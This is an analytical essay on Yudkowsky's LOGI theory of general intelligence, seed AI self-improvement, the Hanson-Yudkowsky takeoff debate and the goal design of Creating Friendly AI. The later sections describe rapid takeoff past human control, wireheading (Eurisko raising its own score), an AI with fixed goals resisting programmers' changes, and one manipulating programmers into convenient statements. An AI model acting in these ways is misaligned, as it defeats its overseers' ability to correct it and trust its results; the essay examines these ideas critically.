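The code level contains functions, data structures, storage and the other things programmers normally deal with. According to Yudkowsky, it should support the senses and include no thoughts, no knowledge of the world and no high-level methods for solving problems. This goes against a programmer's training. If an AI has to put four pegs into four holes, a programmer would naturally write a procedure that counts the pegs. The program then passes the test, but the AI has learned nothing it can use on another problem. Yudkowsky believed that the most important skill for an AI developer was knowing what not to program.

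This left a modest role for a language such as Flare. Yudkowsky wanted modern programming tools because they would save work, but he wrote that they "do not help with AI". He did hope for a language whose programs could survive small changes, since evolution and learning both proceed by such changes. Slightly altering a connection in a neural network usually makes its answers slightly worse, whereas a random change to an ordinary program usually makes it crash. Yudkowsky's "dream solution" was a language in which ordinary code tolerated changes as neural networks do, but he thought this was probably too much to ask. Flare's "armored" code, which was supposed to detect or repair random mutations, had aimed at something similar.

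Another problem in moving a mind from neurons to computer chips was reproducing how much the brain does at once. By Yudkowsky's figures, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in under a second takes fewer than 200 steps in a row. It can still do a lot in that time because a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, can work simultaneously. If each performs one operation per step, the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A 2-gigahertz processor that performed one operation per cycle would perform 2 × 10⁹, so matching the brain would take ten million of them.

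Suppose the brain remembers by comparing the present scene with all its stored memories at once. A programmer could try to speed up this comparison, or could look for a method better suited to a machine that runs steps very quickly, one after another. Yudkowsky's example of such a method was "fuzzy hashing". The program would calculate a short code for each memory, with similar memories usually getting the same code. To remember something, it would calculate the code for the present scene and search only the memories with the same code. It might miss associations that seem obvious to a person, but it would avoid most of the comparisons. This was one of LOGI's more practical suggestions, since computer scientists had published a technique of this kind, locality-sensitive hashing, in 1998.

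Ben Houston, a student of cognitive science and neuroscience in Ottawa, sent comments to SL4 within a day of the first notice. Yudkowsky had written that programming languages handled parallel software badly and that this would probably be one of the greatest challenges. Houston replied that parallel software is difficult and costly in general but can be quite cheap once programmers have settled on a specific algorithm. He pointed to computational pharmacology, where researchers had special-purpose machines that could do several trillion operations a second and cost less than $1 million.

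Houston was probably right about searching through memories, because each processor can check its own share without waiting for the others. His point is less useful for the rest of the project, since Yudkowsky expected AI programmers to write a lot of exploratory code, and the savings come only after that exploration is finished.

Houston also disputed some of the biology. He believed that thinking was parallel at every level, with only a few bottlenecks such as speech, and he had studied neurons that fired at up to about 1,000 times a second. A processor of 2002 was still about two million times faster than those neurons at taking steps in sequence, so Yudkowsky's contrast holds. A slightly longer version of the paper, probably the later one, still contains the sentences that Houston criticized.

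### Senses that run in both directions

A sensory modality extracts structure from raw data in layers, as in Marr's theory of vision. For example, a row of six brightness readings, from dark on the left to light on the right, might be 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8. Subtracting the average of its neighbors from each reading gives 0, 0, −3, 3, 0, 0, which marks the edge and ignores the uniform areas on either side. The result stays the same if every reading rises by 1. A second layer could join such edges into lines, and a third could join lines into shapes. The human retina begins with a similar comparison between each point and its surroundings, and it condenses signals from about 105 million receptors into about a million optic nerve fibers.

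Yudkowsky required the same layers to work in reverse, so that the AI could also imagine things. Each "feature detector" would double as a "feature controller". The visual system sees a pyramid by working from edges up to the shape, and it would imagine one by working from the shape down to the edges and surfaces.

He asked readers to close their eyes and picture a triangular light bulb, and then described what had happened when he tried it:

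1. "Triangular" contributed its shape to the image and not, for example, the color of the triangle he usually pictured.
2. The flat triangle conflicted with the solid bulb, so a pyramid, a related solid shape, took its place.
3. The image still carried the knowledge that light bulbs are made of glass, and he noticed that a glass pyramid would have sharp edges.
4. The edges became rounded, and the image settled.

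He estimated that all this took less than a second. In his theory, an image forms from general features down to details, and each layer either resolves a conflict or passes it back up. He called this "holonic conflict resolution", from a word for something that is both a whole and a part of something larger. He offered the exercise as an illustration, not as evidence, which was sensible because he could glimpse the conflicts but not the process that resolved them.

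Running a detector backward is hard because detectors discard information. In the brightness example, 3, 3, 3, 9, 9, 9 produces the same edge signal as the original row, and so does any other row with the same step in the middle. An instruction to put an edge there therefore does not determine a picture. The controller must also find the missing brightness values, and LOGI gives no method for doing so.

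### The evidence from mental imagery

LOGI's account of imagination depends on the claim that people form mental images in the same brain areas they use for seeing. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought instead that mental images were abstract descriptions, and that volunteers in imagery experiments unconsciously acted out what they knew about sight. Yudkowsky sided with Pylyshyn's main opponent, Stephen Kosslyn.

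One of his main pieces of evidence was an experiment that Finke and Schmidt published in 1977, which used an illusion called the McCollough effect. People who look for a while at green horizontal stripes alternating with red vertical ones afterward see a reddish tint on black-and-white horizontal stripes and a greenish one on vertical stripes. Finke and Schmidt reported a similar but weaker effect from imagined patterns. Few volunteers would have known about the illusion, so they could hardly have faked it. But in the early 1980s other psychologists disputed whether imagery had caused the effect at all, so the experiment is weaker support than LOGI suggests.

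Yudkowsky also cited 1993 brain scans by Kosslyn and colleagues, which detected activity in the primary visual cortex while people formed mental images. This is the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Later scans have confirmed that visualizing involves visual parts of the brain, but results are mixed on whether it regularly activates the primary visual cortex. That matters for LOGI because a complete image would have to extend down to the early layers, where the fine detail is.

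His third piece of evidence was the large number of nerve fibers running back from the visual cortex. Sherman and Koch estimated in 1986 that in a cat, about a million fibers run to the visual cortex from the relay station between it and the eyes, and about ten million run back. Yudkowsky wrote that neuroscience had no standard explanation for these return fibers, and that feature controllers would account for them. Houston answered that quite a few papers discussed their role in controlling the contrast of an image. The large return pathway fits several theories, so it gives little support to any one of them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that LOGI went beyond the neuroscience of the time in requiring feature controllers.

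Even if Kosslyn was right, people might use images without needing them to think. In 2015 the neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues introduced the word "aphantasia" for the condition of people who report that they can't voluntarily picture anything. Many of them reason well and do demanding jobs. Their brains may still form images they aren't aware of, but defending LOGI's claim that way would make it much harder to test.

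### A sense for source code

Yudkowsky advised against giving the first AI human-like vision, which he thought was too complicated and too poorly understood. He suggested three artificial worlds instead, in increasing order of difficulty: billiard balls that obey Newton's laws, a Go board with 100 by 100 points, and program code. The AI would receive accurate data about the basic elements of each world, such as the position of every ball, so its senses would not have to work out solid objects from patterns of light, which is much of what human vision does.

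He based his view of what a sense should detect on Roger Shepard's explanation of why humans have three kinds of color receptor. The way natural surfaces reflect light varies along five to seven independent dimensions, too many for three receptors to capture. But measurements of natural light under 622 conditions showed that it varies along only three: light to dark, yellow to blue, and red to green. Shepard argued that people need exactly three receptors to cancel out these changes in light, so that a fruit looks the same color at noon and at sunset.

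Most mammals have two kinds of color receptor and many birds have four, though they all live under the same natural light, so lighting alone can't explain the number. Yudkowsky thought the main job of a sense was to make a thing appear the same when circumstances change, and that conclusion doesn't depend on lighting explaining the number of receptors.

For code, he took the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A programmer can calculate the nth number by having a function call itself:

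```
fib(n):
    if n < 2, return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

Or the programmer can use a loop:

```
fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    repeat n times: a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to perceive these as the same piece of code, as a person sees the same chess pawn whether it leans left or right. They always give the same answer, but for n = 30, the loop performs 30 additions and the other version performs 1,346,268, because it works out the same small numbers over and over. An AI improving its own code needs to see that difference at least as much as the similarity. The pawn comparison suggests that it could see both, since people notice the tilt as well as the pawn, but Yudkowsky did not propose any features that would let it do so.

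No program can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they do the same thing, but Yudkowsky's design did not require this. He wrote that a code sense that worked equally well on every possible program would probably be a mistake, because human vision also works only on the kinds of scene that people encounter, and not on random dots. He still thought a code sense would be very challenging to build, because small changes to code so often change what it does. A few wrong dots rarely make a pawn look like something else, but replacing one plus sign with a minus sign in either function changes what it calculates.

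*Sensory modality for code*, a later LessWrong post, approaches the idea through robot soccer, in which a program has to find the ball and the robots in the signals from a camera. A soccer robot's programmer knows in advance what a ball looks like and can choose features to match, but LOGI has no comparable list of features for code.

A commenter on *Sensory modality for code* objected that optimally efficient compiled code can't be compressed, so a sense for code would have no regularities to detect. Real programs don't reach that theoretical limit. The commenter estimated that a web browser's compiled code would compress by about half, partly because it contains a lot of ordinary text. The code an AI's programmers wrote for it would presumably have plenty of structure too, though a seed AI that kept optimizing itself might gradually make its own code harder to perceive.

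### Forming the concept "red"

Yudkowsky required that an AI be able to abstract a concept from experience, recognize it in something new and impose it on an imagined scene. He thought that a single stored pattern, the concept's "kernel", should support all three abilities. He wrote that the difficulty of meeting the three requirements together was more like the product of their separate difficulties than the sum.

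His simplest example was a game in which the AI has to choose the objects that open a lock. The rule, which nobody tells the AI, is that red objects work. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that color runs along a single scale from 0 for green to 100 for red, and that five successful keys had these values:

| Key | Color | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 2 |
| 2 | 89 | 9 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 |
| 4 | 91 | 7 |
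| 5 | 93 | 3 |

The sizes are scattered, but the colors form a tight group with an average of 90 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2. If the other objects in the game have colors all along the scale, the grouping is unlikely to be chance. The AI stores "color, 90, plus or minus 2" as the kernel of a new concept.

The AI can then use the kernel both to recognize red objects and to imagine them. A new object with a color of 92 is only one standard deviation from the center, so the AI recognizes it as red. An object with a color of 60 is fifteen standard deviations away, so the AI does not recognize it as red. To imagine a ball as red, the AI sends the value 90 to the feature controller for color and leaves the ball's size and position unchanged. The concept also has a best example and fuzzy edges, as many human concepts do. Psychologists have found that people consider a robin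 a more typical bird than a penguin.

Imposing a concept is harder when the object has more detail. A person who imagines a red lemon still sees its curved surface, texture and shading. If the AI colored every point the same red, it would get a flat patch in the shape of a lemon. Training a neural network to produce imagery that a red-detector scores highly would not solve this, because the flat patch might well score higher than a realistic red lemon. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the kernel to act on the color of the whole surface, which is a high enough feature in the visual system that the shading would adjust automatically. He considered a rule that a concept should change as little of the image as possible, but he was not sure it was right.

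Once the AI has thousands of concepts, it must also find which ones apply to what it is looking at. Yudkowsky suspected that this might take more computation than any other process in the mind. He took some hope from experiments on priming, in which one word makes people quicker to recognize a related one. In 1971 Meyer and Schvaneveldt asked people to decide whether two strings of letters were both words. They answered about 85 milliseconds faster when the words were related, such as "bread" and "butter", than when they were unrelated. Psychologists have repeated this result many times. Yudkowsky took it as a hint that even the brain does not check every concept equally, so an AI might get by with checking the likely ones first. The experiment supports the general idea of using context, but it doesn't show a programmer how to choose the likely concepts.

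### Building "five"

A concept such as "five" cannot come from a single feature unless the programmer has built in a counter. Yudkowsky advised against that shortcut. A counter for billiard balls would not count sounds, groups of balls or the AI's own thoughts unless somebody extended it to each, and the AI could not take it apart to make anything else.

He proposed that the AI remember one group of five things and match it against any new group, one item at a time, without using any item twice. If both groups run out together, the new group has five members. With a group of four, one remembered item is left over, so the match fails.

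Small changes to this procedure give other useful concepts:

| Change to the rule | New concept |
|---|---|
| The remembered group may have items left over | Five or fewer |
| The new group may have items left over | Five or more |
| The new group must have items left over | More than five |
| The AI compares two new groups with each other | The same number |

This is the best worked example in LOGI of why a concept should have parts that the AI can rearrange. Eurisko depended on the same principle. According to Yudkowsky, Lenat found that the hardest part of building it was breaking heuristics into pieces that could change without simply producing errors.

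The AI would develop the matching procedure in stages. It would first learn that objects don't appear or vanish by themselves, then that one peg can't fill two holes, and then to notice when a peg or a hole is left over. Combining these gives one-to-one matching, and adding a remembered example is then enough for "five". If the AI tried to learn everything in one step and got a wrong answer, it couldn't tell which part was at fault.

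Programmers would teach each step with a small challenge, which Yudkowsky called a "microtask". In one version, the AI sees four groups of billiard balls and touches a button next to the group it thinks is correct. It has to choose correctly ten times in a row, with different balls each time. By guessing, it would succeed about once in a million attempts.

The AI may still learn the wrong thing from a microtask. If it takes a fixed time to process each ball, it could pass by learning to recognize groups that take about 20 milliseconds to process. Yudkowsky noted that psychologists had made a similar mistake with babies. Clearfield and Mix showed in 1999 that infants who had seemed to tell small numbers apart in an experiment were responding to the total length of the objects' outlines. He also admitted that the AI would need to understand buttons and groups before it could attempt any microtask.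 Programmers would have to supply those first concepts by hand and let the AI replace them later, as he had planned for the symbol for three billiard balls.

### How much a programmer could build

A programmer in 2002 could have built the lock game in a few days. Billiard balls are easy to simulate, the AI would get their colors and sizes directly, and finding the average and spread of numbers is elementary. The matching procedure for "five" is clear enough to program. Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter, already matched items this way to solve puzzles about strings of letters, such as what "ace" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". But its designers had given Copycat all its concepts in advance and were not studying how a program might form new ones, which was the part LOGI most needed.

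The method for "red" can fail when a concept depends on more than one feature. Suppose that the keys are small red balls and large green ones. Neither color nor size alone reveals the rule, so the AI has to look at both together. If its senses detect 50 features, there are 50 single features to check, but 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, and each pair or set can follow many kinds of rule. Yudkowsky suspected that a good design would have a repertoire of methods for forming concepts. The only general one he described in detail was looking for a cluster in a single feature, and he said that this was not enough.

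LOGI's account of the triangular light bulb is even further from a program. The AI would have to know that "triangular" refers to shape, find "pyramid" when the flat triangle does not fit, and work out that sharp edges can be rounded. Yudkowsky guessed that the mind stores shape as the usual meaning of "triangular", and that it tries several related concepts at once and keeps the one that fits best. These are reasonable guesses, but a programmer would still need to know how the AI stores a shape, how it measures the fit and where the option of rounding an edge comes from. "Holonic conflict resolution" is a name for a process that does all this. Yudkowsky wrote that he meant it as a framework for specific methods, but LOGI contains hardly any of them.

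Yudkowsky acknowledged this in his conclusion, calling the paper "a descriptive rather than a constructive account". He credited the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou with one of its main foundations, the idea that concepts are built from perception and can produce mental images. He had discovered Barsalou's 1999 paper while editing his own draft. Barsalou was trying to explain human thinking and did not need to solve the programming problem, but Yudkowsky intended to solve it and wrote that he would start building a mind as soon as the institute found the money.

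## LOGI on how a seed AI would improve itself

The last part of LOGI assumes that programmers have built a mind with all five levels, and discusses what happens once that mind can work on its own design. Yudkowsky admitted that this might look like hubris, but he thought the conclusions should influence how people built the early versions. He also warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because a program with no intelligence to apply to its own code would remain an optimizing compiler.

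### The advantages of a machine mind

Yudkowsky listed more advantages for an AI than for the human brain, but he thought the brain would probably keep some advantages over an AI running on foreseeable hardware. The brain has far more raw computing power, and its neurons recognize and complete patterns without special programming. Evolution has also put more design work into the brain's simpler parts than a team of programmers could, and the brain has a long record of working.

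| Advantage | How it would help |
|---|---|
| New senses | A sense for code would show the AI structure that human programmers have to work out by reasoning |
| Mixing deliberate and automatic thought | The AI could run simple trains of thought at high speed, or apply its full intelligence to jobs the brain does automatically, such as forming a concept |
| Introspection | The AI could observe and change how it stores memories or directs its attention |
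| More hardware | Its owners could buy or rent more processors |
| Merging | AIs could exchange memories and skills directly, or work as one large mind |
| Different hardware strengths | Computers store data exactly, calculate precisely and can record every step a program takes |
| Serial speed | A processor takes billions of steps a second, one after another |
| Freedom from outdated drives | The AI need not have tastes and moods that suited human ancestors but now get in the way, such as boredom with useful work |
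| Designs evolution never tried | Programmers can make several changes at once, while evolution needs a path on which every step pays for itself |
| Self-improvement | A smarter AI is better at finding the next improvement |

The genetic code illustrates the limits of evolution. DNA specifies proteins in three-letter units called codons. Its four letters make 64 codons, which stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many codons are redundant. Evolution can't give a spare codon a new meaning, because genes throughout the organism already use it and would all have to change together. A programmer would replace every use of the spare codon with an equivalent codon, then give the spare one a new meaning.

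Yudkowsky's figures for hardware are less persuasive. Over about five million years, human ancestors evolved a prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, six times as large as expected for a primate of their size. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. But six times the computing power may add very little ability. A program that considers 30 moves in each position of a game needs 30 times as much computing power to look one move further ahead, so a sixfold increase lets it look about half a move further. Yudkowsky acknowledged that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware.

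He also cautioned that a real AI would not automatically inherit the strengths of ordinary programs, any more than a human has the characteristics of a single cell. This caution applies to several items on his list. For example, a mind that forms fuzzy concepts from messy experience might misremember a conversation even if its hardware stores every bit correctly.

### Neurons and processors

The speed comparison sets a neuron's 200 signals a second against a processor's two billion cycles. Dividing one by the other gives

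2,000,000,000 ÷ 200 = 10,000,000.

The ten-million-to-one ratio compares the speed of one processor with that of one neuron, and a thought uses many neurons at once. The ratio therefore doesn't show that a mind could think ten million times as fast as a person, which would mean getting through a year's thought in about three seconds. By the earlier estimate, the whole brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a processor that does one operation per cycle would need ten million seconds, or 116 days, to do one second of the brain's work.

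Its actual thinking speed would therefore depend on how many operations a thought requires:

| Operations needed for one second of human thought | Time on one processor | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁶, as many as the whole brain performs | 116 days | Ten million times slower |
| 2 × 10¹² | 17 minutes | 1,000 times slower |
| 2 × 10⁹ | 1 second | The same |
| 2 × 10⁶ | A thousandth of a second | 1,000 times faster |

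To keep pace with a person, an AI on one processor would have to think using a ten-millionth as many operations as the brain. Nobody knew whether that was possible, because thought might require most of the brain's operations or only a small fraction of them.

More processors would help, but they would spend much of their time waiting for one another. A fast nerve signal travels 150 meters a second, so it can cover 75 centimeters, enough to cross the brain, in the two-hundredth of a second between a neuron's signals. Light travels only 15 centimeters in one cycle of a 2-gigahertz processor, so a message across a 30-meter machine room would take at least 200 cycles. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and noted that memory was already limiting computers more than processor speed was.

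His own claim was more modest than the ratio suggests. He thought an AI's simple, routine thinking might run orders of magnitude faster than its more demanding thinking. He also thought that, with enough hardware or a good enough design, even its full intelligence might run substantially faster than a person's. The table supports the claim about routine thinking, because a chain of simple steps may need few operations, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to outpace a person at the creative work of redesigning a mind.

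### Improving the improver

In his case for recursive self-improvement, Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from what it improves. Evolution improved the brains of human ancestors, and each useful gene made others more useful, so development sped up, but evolution still worked by mutation and selection. People then used those brains to accumulate knowledge, which made further knowledge easier to acquire, while their brains stayed much the same. He called both processes "weakly self-improving".

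LOGI has no equations, but the difference is easy to write down. If K is a society's knowledge and c is its people's ability to add to it, then

dK/dt = c × K.

If c is constant, knowledge grows exponentially. In a "strongly self-improving" process, what the AI learns also raises c. Yudkowsky concluded from this that progress could be slower than exponential at first, because the AI would begin with very little ability, and faster than exponential later.

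Some critics had objected that the idea of an intelligence modifying itself is circular. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would work on its parts, such as the procedure that finds memories, rather than on "intelligence" as a single thing. That answers the logical objection, but improving one part may achieve little. Suppose that finding memories takes up 10 percent of the AI's running time and the AI makes it ten times as fast. A job that took 100 minutes now takes 91, so the AI is about 10 percent faster at everything, including its next redesign. If it understands no other part of itself, the improvement stops there. LOGI acknowledges this, and expects each improvement to add little to the AI's ability to improve itself further until the AI has taken over much of its own design.

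### The stages of a seed AI

Yudkowsky described four stages, which he called epochs, on each of three scales. An AI could move along the scales at different paces.

| Stage | Understanding of its code | Self-improvement | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rewrites code without changing the method | Applies fixed routines until they find nothing more | Helps no more than an ordinary compiler |
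| 2 | Sees what two methods with the same purpose have in common | Finds more by using more computing power, at exponentially rising cost | Improves a few parts, while programmers do nearly everything |
| 3 | Invents methods and tests them against simple measures of usefulness | Has many small improvements in view, but only programmers can open up new kinds | Does a significant share, while programmers supply most of the creativity |
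| 4 | Connects its code to an idea of what intelligence is, and can add new processes | Sometimes becomes smart enough to see new kinds of improvement | Does the same kind of work as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

Yudkowsky measured overall intelligence separately, from single-purpose tools through "prehuman" minds to "infrahuman" ones, whose intelligence is basically like a human's but much weaker. His test for the infrahuman level was whether people talking to the AI recognized that they were talking to a mind.

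Yudkowsky deliberately left out the next stages because AI researchers considered the subject taboo. The AI would match the programmers and then overtake them. Eventually it would reach "open-ended self-improvement", where carrying out all the improvements it could see would make it smart enough to see more, without human help.

### Can a weak mind make useful changes?

Every stage after the second depends on an AI making worthwhile changes while it is still less intelligent than its programmers. Yudkowsky's best evidence was the optimizing compiler, which has no general intelligence but improves most code better than a person would, because it is fast and not subject to boredom. An AI might apply the same persistence to larger parts of a program. If it also had a sense for code, he thought it might program better than humans before its general intelligence reached the human level.

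Compilers show that a program can usefully change code without understanding its purpose. But a compiler has a clear standard for success, since the new code must do exactly what the old code did. There is no equally clear standard for whether a change makes a mind more intelligent. Yudkowsky wrote that compiler optimization does nothing to improve how a program is organized. He expected a young AI to work on small parts with simple measures of performance supplied by its programmers, much like the test loop planned for Flare. That seems feasible, but it would get the AI only to the second stage.

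He also pointed out that evolution had produced general intelligence without having any itself, so in theory a self-improving system might manage without it too. But evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms to test, so its success doesn't show that an unintelligent search would work in a computer within a useful time.

Yudkowsky thought it would be "biological chauvinism" to claim that an AI with human-level intelligence could never learn to improve its own source code, since humans had learned to write it. That is reasonable, but one such AI working at human speed would add only 5 percent to a team of twenty programmers. To have a much larger effect, it would have to run faster, run as many copies, or be unusually good at the work, and the first two depend on hardware.

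### Does ability outrun difficulty?

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to climbing a ladder, where the AI must be able to see enough improvements from each rung to reach the next, and to a row of dominoes, where the arrangement matters more than the size of the first push. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 others, one improvement produces ten in all and the process dies out, but at an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred.

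He developed this in 2008, in a debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. MIRI later published their blog posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's ability. He argued that a self-improving process should either "flatline", as Eurisko and self-optimizing compilers do, or explode. He said anything in between would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, and he called that range an "extremely narrow" keyhole.

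In a simple model of self-improvement, an AI takes a year to double its ability as a designer. It then works twice as fast, but the next doubling may take more work than the last. Ten doublings would make it about a thousand times as able.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for the second doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 6 months | 2 years |
| 1.8 times as much | 11 months | 6.5 years |
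| Twice as much | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.2 times as much | 13 months | 16 years |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 113 years |

Doublings speed up if each takes less than twice the work of the one before, and slow down if each takes more. But a thousandfold gain would be large whether it took 6.5 or 16 years, and people would have time to react in either case.

The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If it were a day instead of a year, the three middle rows would take between one and just over two weeks. A hard takeoff therefore needs a short first doubling as well as manageable difficulty, and LOGI estimates neither. Yudkowsky wrote that he had "no idea how fast progress will occur" once self-improvement became open-ended, although *Creating Friendly AI* had already given a figure of days or hours.

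Yudkowsky took his evidence about difficulty from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size, and the later steps in human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. He concluded that evolution had not met diminishing returns in improving brains up to the human level. However, only creatures whose ancestors evolved that far can study their own evolution, so they would probably see fairly steady progress in their past even if most lineages get stuck. The evidence also covers only brains up to the human level, which is where the takeoff is supposed to begin.

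LOGI uses a similar selection effect to argue that AI would not stay near human intelligence for long. Humans find themselves at this level because they were the first species smart enough to ask the question, not because it marks a limit. For an AI to stop there, obstacles would have to block every route to higher intelligence at the same point, which Yudkowsky thought too great a coincidence. He had made a simpler version of this argument in his 1999 plan.

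The argument works against a permanent stop in the human range but shows little about how fast an AI would pass through it. An AI that doubled its ability every five years, and needed three doublings to get from the weakest human performance to the strongest, would spend 15 years in that range even with no special obstacle. It might also slow down there, and not by coincidence, because its teachers could pass on only what humans already knew.

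### Hanson's objection

Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead of everyone else. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart's team invented the mouse and demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought that a glimpse of modern software would not have helped the team much. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

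In a 2010 post comparing minds to cities, he imagined theorists discovering a deep mathematical theory of cities and using it to design one that outcompetes all others. Nobody expects this, he wrote, because a city works well when people get a great many details right. He thought a mind also has many parts that depend on one another, so its designers would do best to improve it gradually.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had never changed the brains of the people using them. A seed AI that found a better way to store memories could adopt it at once and use it in its next research. He thought people underestimated this difference because they notice their knowledge but not the mental machinery behind it. A chimpanzee's brain has much of the same structure as a human's, but nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France.

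Some months before the exchange about Engelbart, Hanson had argued that an AI able to change itself might still lack "the wisdom to usefully make such changes". He also thought Douglas Lenat might have been right to conclude from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If so, an AI would gain less from redesigning itself than Yudkowsky expected, and it would still have to acquire its knowledge piece by piece. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc, the huge collection of hand-written facts that Lenat built next, as nearly all "fake knowledge". That repeats LOGI's objection to bare labels and is a good criticism of Cyc, but it does not show that knowledge matters less than design.

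Hanson also tested the theory against history. If changes to the improver matter most, the greatest accelerations should have followed inventions such as writing and science. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Yudkowsky objected that he was interested in how quickly new designs replace old ones, while Hanson was measuring population and production. This distinction is fair, but it makes Yudkowsky's theory much harder to test, because there are better historical records of people and goods than of design.

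*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, though Yudkowsky understood him to predict that the economy would double every month after the next great innovation, growing about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson had difficulty accepting that an AI could double its ability in something like an hour, too fast for rival teams to respond. At a slower pace, rivals could copy what worked, and shared standards and leaked information would help them keep up.

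LOGI partly anticipates the point about sharing. Yudkowsky wrote that people cooperate on hard problems because they can't combine into "one big human". Although six humans have an advantage over one, he wrote, a single human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. A sufficiently capable AI might therefore not need a community. In the debate, he added that AI projects with different values would be less willing to share than Engelbart and his fellow scientists were.

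This answer applies only after the AI has become more capable than the community it replaces. Until then, human programmers have to supply most of the improvements, and LOGI gives strong reasons to expect that a great many will be needed. Its opening attack on "physics envy" closely resembles Hanson's comparison with a city. If LOGI and Hanson were right about this, a small private team working alone would have found it very hard to get a seed AI to the fourth stage.

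## What Yudkowsky later rejected, and what he kept

LOGI discusses at length how an AI might become more capable, but only briefly what goals it would have. Yudkowsky had addressed that question a year earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2008 he described how he had come to think his early plans would have ended in disaster, though he never gave up the idea of a self-improving AI.

### A theory of goals

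*Creating Friendly AI* began in September 2000 as a short supplement to "Coding a Transhuman AI". Yudkowsky reported in a message of 18 April 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, that the supplement had reached 740 kilobytes, more than twice the length of the rest of the paper. The finished version followed in June, a day after the institute published guidelines for other AI developers.

The work took its theory of intelligence from "General Intelligence and Seed AI" and added a design for the AI's goals. Yudkowsky rejected any safeguard that depended on the AI being limited in intelligence or holding a false belief, because a self-improving AI would outgrow it. He also assumed that nobody could restrain the AI by force, so safety had to come from its goals.

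His main proposal was that the AI should treat its goals as uncertain and its programmers' statements as evidence about them. Suppose an AI that controls traffic thinks there is a 30 percent chance that letting an ambulance through matters more than keeping the other cars moving. A programmer tells it that the ambulance does matter more, and the AI expects programmers to be right about such things 95 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance rises to

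(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.89.

An AI that is unsure what its goals should be has a reason to listen to a programmer who wants to change them, while an AI with fixed goals has a reason to resist. Uncertainty about goals helps only if the AI treats the programmer's statements as evidence about what its goals should be. If it values the statements themselves, it can arrange for programmers to say convenient things. AI researchers developed a similar idea mathematically in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

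The design also covered several ways goals can fail. In a "subgoal stomp", a subgoal, such as getting more computing power, displaces the goal it was supposed to serve. In "wireheading", a program raises its own score without doing the work, as Eurisko had done. Yudkowsky proposed "wisdom tournaments" to look for such weaknesses. The AI would make decisions under simulated handicaps, such as missing knowledge or bugs in its code, and check whether it still chose well.

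Yudkowsky wanted the AI to correct its programmers' philosophical mistakes as well as their factual ones. If a later researcher wrote a better book called "Creating Friendlier AI", an ideal Friendly AI would redesign itself to follow it. But he did not have a complete account of what counts as better, and he revised this part of the theory first.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated the theory's definition of Friendliness. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agreed. Yudkowsky joked that the paper should not become "dreadfully obsolete" until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and then added that the insight had taken two days.

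In *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, a LessWrong discussion from around 2011, a reader asked whether *Creating Friendly AI* was still worth reading. One poster answered that the 2004 paper had largely made it obsolete, and another mentioned that Yudkowsky himself insisted it was out of date. But the 2004 paper updated only the objective, not the mechanisms for learning goals and surviving errors. Several posters still recommended the older work. One pointed to its argument that an AI would not resent serving humans, since resentment evolved in people and isn't a property of minds in general. Another said that some people at the institute thought it made important points that appeared nowhere else.

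### The idea of an optimization process

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled an objection to LOGI that he had at first brushed aside. After the draft went online, a reader, Emil Gilliam, pointed out that Yudkowsky's view of AI looked much like his view of human intelligence. LOGI described the levels of human thought and proposed no different levels for a machine. Gilliam asked whether Yudkowsky was staying too close to the human design.

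Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" might be possible in theory, but engineers could not understand anything so alien while building it. By 2008, he regarded this argument as an excuse. He wrote that people who really understand something can usually rebuild it in almost any shape, whereas those who don't understand flight think a flying machine needs feathers. The comparison is fair but incomplete, since the Wright brothers learned something about controlling an aircraft from watching birds twist their wings.

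Yudkowsky finally dropped the human model because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. In 2002 he had been thinking about human intelligence and natural selection, two things that produce complicated designs, and had treated them as opposites. For the story he needed a third, a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen without thinking or evolving. It resembled what he called an Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that keeps restarting time until a chosen result occurs.

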